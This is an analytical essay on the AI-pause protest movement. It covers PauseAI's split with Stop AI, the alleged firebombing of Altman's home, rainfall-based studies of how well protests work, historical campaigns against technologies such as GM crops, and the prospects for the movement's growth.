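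PauseAI is not known to have answered Trazzi directly. It comes closest in its organising guide, where it says that even a one-person protest can have a big impact if the media cover it. Protesters also show that they care enough to give up their time. This is a fair defence of small protests as publicity, but Trazzi was asking about pressure on a company, and press coverage of a single afternoon seldom does a company any harm.

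A better defence is that PauseAI mainly wants governments to act, so its protests need to impress politicians more than inconvenience DeepMind. Even PauseAI UK's open letter to DeepMind relied on politicians' signatures. The hunger strikers, by contrast, made their demands of the AI companies. Trazzi himself cites media and online attention as a sign of his success, and PauseAI also seeks that attention. His criticism is strongest when PauseAI protests outside a company's office and asks the company to change its conduct.

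### The activists who left to break the law

PauseAI US had to decide early on whether to allow nonviolent lawbreaking. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, wanted to chain themselves to the doors of OpenAI and obstruct the exits. The leadership refused. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. In 2024 the two men founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence.

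PauseAI US did work with Kirchner before Stop AI existed, on the protest at OpenAI in February 2024. He was then organising protests under the name "No AGI". PauseAI US says in its statement that the protest followed its usual standards on nonviolence and the law, and that it has never worked with Stop AI.

Stop AI then used tactics that PauseAI had refused to allow. WIRED reported that police arrested protesters in February 2025 for locking the front doors of OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Reichstadter, who also held a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, went to jail that December for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises. The prosecutions brought publicity when a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena during an on-stage interview in November 2025, an incident that made national news. PauseAI's lawful protests have rarely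 had such coverage in America.

On 21 November, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after a report that a man linked to Stop AI wanted to hurt them. Goldman identifies him as Kirchner and writes that people who called the police said he had threatened to "murder people" at several OpenAI offices. WIRED heard a police recording that included an allegation that he might have bought weapons. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat.

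Stop AI said that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's funds, and had made statements renouncing nonviolence. The group expelled him, told the police he might be dangerous, and warned the main AI companies after finding his home unlocked and empty. It said it knew of no specific threat. No attack took place, and Kirchner was still missing in July 2026.

One man's alleged breakdown is not enough to show that locking doors leads to threats of murder, or that PauseAI was therefore right to forbid lawbreaking. Stop AI had been committed to nonviolence from the start, and its own members raised the alarm. PauseAI US did benefit from having refused to break the law, because it could point to a disagreement that predated the scandal. But it had to issue a statement explaining that it was a different organisation. A moderate group can still share the reputation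 of a radical flank it has expelled, especially when their names are so similar.

### The attack on Altman's home

PauseAI found it harder to distance itself from the attack of April 2026, because the suspect had used its Discord server. Prosecutors allege that at about 3:30 a.m. on 10 April, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to the top of a gate. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters with a jug of kerosene, tried to break in, and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt.

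The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists charges of attempted arson and several offences involving incendiary devices. Moreno-Gama faces separate federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Federal prosecutors say he was carrying a document that opposed AI and gave the names and addresses of AI executives and investors. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May. A week later a judge refused him bail, judging him a danger to the public but accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill.

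His lawyer says he was acutely psychotic at the time. At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, in which treatment replaces ordinary prosecution, but his lawyers were not then asking for it. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No later ruling is known, and the accusations remain unproven.

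In its statement on the attack, PauseAI said that the suspect had joined its public server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None contained an explicit call to violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had held no role, joined no campaign and attended no event. PauseAI banned him after news of the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but others intervened once they realised that investigators might need the messages.

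Goldman quotes one of the posts, from December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." It isn't clear whether this message led to the warning. A volunteer urging friends to write to Parliament could have posted the same words, so a moderator has little evidence of what the writer intends. Stop AI says he also joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would.

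PauseAI described the attack as the act of "a lone individual". *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were investigating whether the suspect had had help, and wanted to identify a young woman who had called his hotel to request a late checkout. Nothing in that inquiry pointed to PauseAI, but it was premature to say that the attacker had acted alone.

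Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that PauseAI's rules miss the real problem, which is that constant warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody tells them to hurt anyone. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that people too easily confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can feed extremism. He cites the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery.

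PauseAI replies, much as Lubrano does, that without organised peaceful movements, frightened people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint or offer them another way to act. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, likewise said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do".

Weiss-Blatt and PauseAI could both be right. Warnings of extinction might push a few unstable people towards violence, while organised campaigning draws others away from it. The suspect's case cannot show which effect is larger. He had read the warnings, but his lawyers blame psychosis. He also had peaceful options for two years, but PauseAI says he never took them up. PauseAI was too quick to dismiss its critics as opportunists, since Weiss-Blatt's argument doesn't depend on whether the suspect was a member.

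The rules on lawful protest could have done little in any case, because they bind people who come to a protest or sign up as volunteers, and he had apparently done neither. PauseAI could only moderate his messages on a chat server that anyone may join. A warning was a reasonable response to an ambiguous message, but it did not reveal whatever he may have been planning.

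## Do earlier movements show that PauseAI's approach can work?

Earlier movements offer PauseAI some encouragement but no close precedent. Large peaceful protests have shifted votes in American elections, and campaigners have helped to stop or delay several technologies. But in most of those cases, only one government or institution had to give way. PauseAI wants rival governments to restrain an industry that they consider vital. Its London protests started very small but are growing quickly.

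### Using rain to measure protest

It is hard to tell whether protests change opinion, because people may protest most where opinion is already changing. Some researchers address this by comparing counties where it rained unexpectedly on the day of a protest with counties that stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home, and which counties it hits is close to chance, so if the two groups later vote differently, the protests are the most likely reason.

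In 2013 Madestam and colleagues applied this method to the Tea Party rallies of April 2009, which were conservative American protests against taxes and government spending. Where it had rained, the Republican share of the vote in a later election was about 1.5 percentage points lower. Democrats made no matching gain in votes, so the rallies probably worked by getting sympathisers to vote rather than by converting opponents. The researchers repeated the calculation with rain on 627 other dates, and almost none produced as large an effect.

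Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) studied the first Earth Day, in April 1970, which is closer to PauseAI's case because it promoted an issue instead of a party. Rain that day predicted people's attitudes to the environment in surveys taken from 1977 to 1993. It also predicted more birth defects, which pollution can cause, about ten years later. Rain on other days predicted neither the attitudes nor the birth defects.

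The evidence from Black Americans' protests has weaknesses. Wasow (2020) used rainfall to estimate the effect of violent protests in the 1960s, but not of peaceful ones, and found that the violent protests cut the Democratic share of the white vote by about 5.6 points. His evidence that peaceful protests helped comes from comparing similar counties with and without such protests, so protesters may have been active where opinion was already shifting. Klein Teeselink and Melios used rainfall to estimate that the Black Lives Matter protests of 2020 raised the Democratic vote by 2.7 points. But rain a month before the protests began had nearly the same apparent effect, which suggests that something other than the protests explains the result.

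A reviewer who checked these studies left out the Black Lives Matter result and combined the Tea Party and Earth Day findings with a study of the 2017 Women's March. The combined results suggest that peaceful protests raised support by about 1.6 points. If there were an equal number of unpublished studies that found no effect, the estimate would fall to 0.8 points. The reviewer is 90% confident that protests work in some contexts, but unsure how far the results generalise. The reviewer had donated to PauseAI US and admitted to hoping that protests work.

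These results offer only limited support for PauseAI's approach. The protests were all large, nationwide and American, and their demands already had wide support. Voters could also reward a party or a candidate, but they do not vote on treaties, and a small swing in one country would not bind another. Social Change Lab reviewed the research and has low confidence that protests influence policy or policymakers' beliefs, and PauseAI's account of how legislators are persuaded depends on that influence.

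PauseAI UK can point to one possible success of its own. A couple of months after it published its open letter to DeepMind, Google gave Britain's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK thinks the letter was part of the reason. That is plausible, though Google may have planned to give access anyway, and early access is a far smaller concession than not building the model.

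### Technologies that campaigners helped to stop

The most detailed search for precedents comes from a researcher who has joined several AI protests but did this work independently of PauseAI. The main comparison is with the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops, which PauseAI is not known to have used as a model.

In the mid-1980s most Europeans had barely heard of genetic modification. Activists had been questioning its safety for about a decade when the outbreak of mad cow disease, the arrival of the first GM crops in Europe, and the cloning of Dolly the sheep drew attention to it in 1996 and 1997. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve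 any more GM crops, beginning an unofficial moratorium that lasted until at least 2002. Two decades later, European farmers were still growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

The European campaign against GM food won without huge marches, which is encouraging for a group of PauseAI's size. But it also had advantages that PauseAI lacks. Green parties sat in several governments, a few countries could block approvals for the whole EU, and shoppers gained little from GM food and could easily refuse it. Some activists also destroyed experimental crops, which helped reduce the number of field trials from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The campaign is therefore a poor test of whether lawful protest is enough.

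The researcher spent only a few hours on each of the other cases and estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the probability of the outcome.

| Technology | What happened | Estimated effect of protest | What else helps to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard's experiment on reflecting sunlight | Harvard put a test flight planned for 2021 on hold and never flew it | 30–60 points | Universities are more sensitive to criticism than companies |
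| GM crops in Europe | Governments approved no new crops from 1999 until at least 2002 | 30–50 | Allies in government, national vetoes, food scares |
| American nuclear weapons | President Reagan turned towards arms control, and treaties followed in 1987 and 1991 | 20–40 for Reagan's turn, 5–15 for the treaties | A Soviet leadership willing to negotiate |
| German nuclear power | Germany closed its reactors between 2011 and 2023 | 10–30 | The Fukushima accident, the Green Party's electoral strength |
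| CFCs | The United States and other countries banned many uses from the late 1970s, and a global treaty followed in 1987 | 5–25 for national bans, 1–10 for stricter global rules | Scientific advice, profitable substitutes |
| Swedish nuclear weapons | Sweden gave up its programme in 1968 | 1–15 | High cost, doubtful military value |

These numbers are informed guesses, and the researcher chose technologies that someone had managed to restrain, so they can't show how often such campaigns fail. They are still discouraging for PauseAI. In both cases that led to a treaty, the researcher gave protest much less credit for the international agreement than for the national change that came before it. Extinction Rebellion, which broke the law, received the highest estimate, 40 to 70 points, for its effect on British emissions targets in 2019.

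### Why AI may be harder to stop

GM crops had little military value, and a European government could reject them whatever other countries did. The United States and China both treat AI as a source of economic and military strength, so either may fear that pausing alone would give the other the lead. Sweden's decision shows that a country can give up a powerful weapon, but Sweden had concluded that the bomb was of limited use to it. Reagan negotiated despite his advisers' reluctance, but the missiles already existed and each side could count them. PauseAI UK argues that governments could enforce a pause because so few companies make the advanced chips that frontier AI needs. That would help with verification, but governments would first have to want a pause.

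Commercial resistance is also growing. In 2023 the researcher was encouraged that AI companies were probably not lobbying as hard as the biotechnology industry had in the 1990s. That comparison is now badly out of date. In *Freeze AI!*, the journalist Lovely (2026) writes that Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that of any other company its size. CFC makers could switch to selling substitutes, but companies that sell frontier AI have no comparable alternative.

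Most of the earlier campaigns also had a disaster or an alarming discovery to point to. Campaigners against nuclear weapons could cite Hiroshima, Germany decided to close its reactors after Fukushima, and the discovery of the ozone hole in 1985 helped produce the treaty on CFCs two years later. AI has caused few visible disasters, and one large enough to persuade everyone might come too late. The GM campaign suggests that the technology itself needn't cause a disaster, since mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic modification. Support for PauseAI also surged in September 2026 without a catastrophe.

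The greatest difference between PauseAI and earlier movements may be how much time they have. Joseph Miller takes hope from how quickly British abolitionists changed public opinion, but they changed the law much more slowly. They launched their national campaign in 1787, and Parliament banned the slave trade twenty years later. It voted to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833, and most of the people it freed had to keep working for their former owners until 1838. Some PauseAI supporters fear human extinction within a decade. If they are right, a campaign as slow as the abolitionists' would succeed too late.

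### Is PauseAI growing fast enough?

PauseAI UK expects to grow as AI improves. It assumes that people differ in how much evidence they need before they worry about superhuman AI, so each advance leads more of them to worry. It says attendance at its protests has doubled about every seven months since it began, though it calls this growth "(very) roughly exponential".

The London march of 28 February 2026 drew about 300 people. At PauseAI UK's rate of doubling every seven months, the forecast attendance for the rally of 21 November, 8.7 months later, was about 710 (300 × 2^(8.7/7)). Mills reported around 1,000, some 40% more.

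That is a good result for PauseAI, but two crowd estimates are weak evidence of a trend. Attendance was doubling every five months if 1,000 people came in November, but only once a year if 500 came, which would fit the reports of "hundreds". The two events also differed, since Pull the Plug brought perhaps half of February's marchers. The rate doesn't fit the group's early history either. Counting back from 300 gives about eleven protesters in May 2023, but the first London protest, held that month, had two.

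November's turnout may owe more to a burst of news than to steady growth. Miller told Foot in September that PauseAI had been following an exponential curve for three years, and then "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Such a jump could be the start of faster growth, or it could fade as news coverage declines.

Even if marches keep doubling in size every seven months, PauseAI would need 6.6 doublings to grow from 1,000 marchers to 100,000. That would take just under four years, until the autumn of 2030. Reaching a million would take nearly six years. PauseAI UK imagines a march of a million people in one of its two scenarios for success, but expects one only after a serious AI catastrophe short of extinction.

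Its other scenario needs far fewer people. PauseAI UK would have 10,000 dedicated volunteers, about twenty for each member of Parliament, who would write, call and turn up together at meetings. It compares them to the American sugar lobby, whose supporters once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks. This plan is more realistic than a giant march and fits PauseAI's theory about constituencies better. September's sign-ups gave PauseAI plenty of people to recruit from. But the sugar callers feared for their jobs, and PauseAI has yet to show that many of its new supporters will work that hard over a danger they have not seen.

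### Movements that seem to begin large

Some critics doubt that PauseAI's small protests will lead to large ones, because successful movements often seem to have been large from the start. Elmore answers that large protests follow years of groundwork, which people later forget.

The American campaign for a nuclear freeze offers evidence both for and against PauseAI's approach. Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst, published a four-page call in 1980 for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. That year, activists put the idea to voters in three state senate districts in Massachusetts, and 59% approved, although Reagan carried the same districts. In June 1982 about a million people marched to Central Park in New York. Local and state votes on the freeze eventually covered about a third of the American electorate.

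The freeze shows that a movement can grow much faster than PauseAI has, but it could build on existing organisations, including peace groups, trade unions and churches. Lovely cites the historian Henry Maar, who considers religious groups the freeze's most important backers and calls the Catholic bishops its "moral backbone". PauseAI has no such network. Its volunteers have built new local groups, which is slower than winning over organisations that already have millions of members.

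The freeze movement also succeeded only in part, since the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed to the freeze that the marchers wanted. Their treaties of 1987 and 1991 went further than a freeze in one way, by cutting the numbers of some weapons, but research and production continued. An equivalent outcome for AI might be limits on the most dangerous systems while companies kept building new ones, which PauseAI would probably not consider safe.

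### Could a mass movement backfire?

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that a mass movement for AI safety would polarise the issue or be taken over by people with other aims. Once one political side had adopted AI safety as its cause, the other would have a reason to oppose it, and the experts who had helped start the movement would be unable to stop it.

PauseAI UK answers that having its demand in its name protects it from distortion. But the name can only protect PauseAI itself. Larger groups can build a movement around different demands without taking over PauseAI, and the public may not notice the difference. The freeze suggests that polarisation is avoidable, since it won votes in places that had backed Reagan.

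PauseAI has conceded that governments sometimes act without a mass movement. On 12 June 2026 the American Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Fournes replied that such decisions are easy to reverse, and this one was reversed in less than three weeks. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

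The withdrawal still shows that a government can stop a powerful AI company overnight. But public support might not have made the ban last, because officials may have lifted it for reasons that no protest would have changed. The European restrictions on GM crops are better evidence for Fournes's argument, since public hostility to the crops was strong and the restrictions have lasted for decades.

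### The October walkout

Irreplaceable, a non-profit separate from PauseAI, organised the largest test of public protest against AI in the United States. On 20 October 2026, activists in 50 cities and on college campuses walked out to demand a freeze on AI development, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had launched Irreplaceable only that August.

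Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists eighteen partners, including a national nurses' union and three climate or environmental groups (the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch). Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is on the list, although their members may have taken part. Irreplaceable also borrows from the nuclear freeze movement. It tells supporters that experts called a nuclear freeze naive until a million people marched and the two superpowers "stepped back from the brink". This account gives the march more credit than the history supports.

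The known turnouts were small. KQED counted about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, and News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reported dozens at one college near New York City. No national total is known. The walkout may have resembled PauseAI's own international protests, in which many small gatherings looked impressive when added together.

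The walkout supports PauseAI's theory that a movement must exist before a sudden wave of concern. Irreplaceable could act within six weeks of September's warnings because its partners already had members, staff and local branches. But people had built most of those organisations for other causes. If unions and climate groups can mobilise people against AI that quickly, the United States may not need PauseAI's slower method of training new organisers city by city.

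The walkout also somewhat supports Leicht's warning. The protesters in San Francisco carried signs about data centres and water, and Irreplaceable's complaints include lost jobs, surveillance and climate damage. The two senators it quotes, Bernie Sanders and Chris Murphy, both sit with the Democrats. Sanders has introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, so the movement now has the kind of political ally AI protesters lacked in 2023, but only on one side. The protesters mainly wanted Congress to set rules for American companies, whereas PauseAI wants a treaty that binds every country. PauseAI could still help this larger movement by persuading Irreplaceable's partners to demand such a treaty, but it is not known to have done so.
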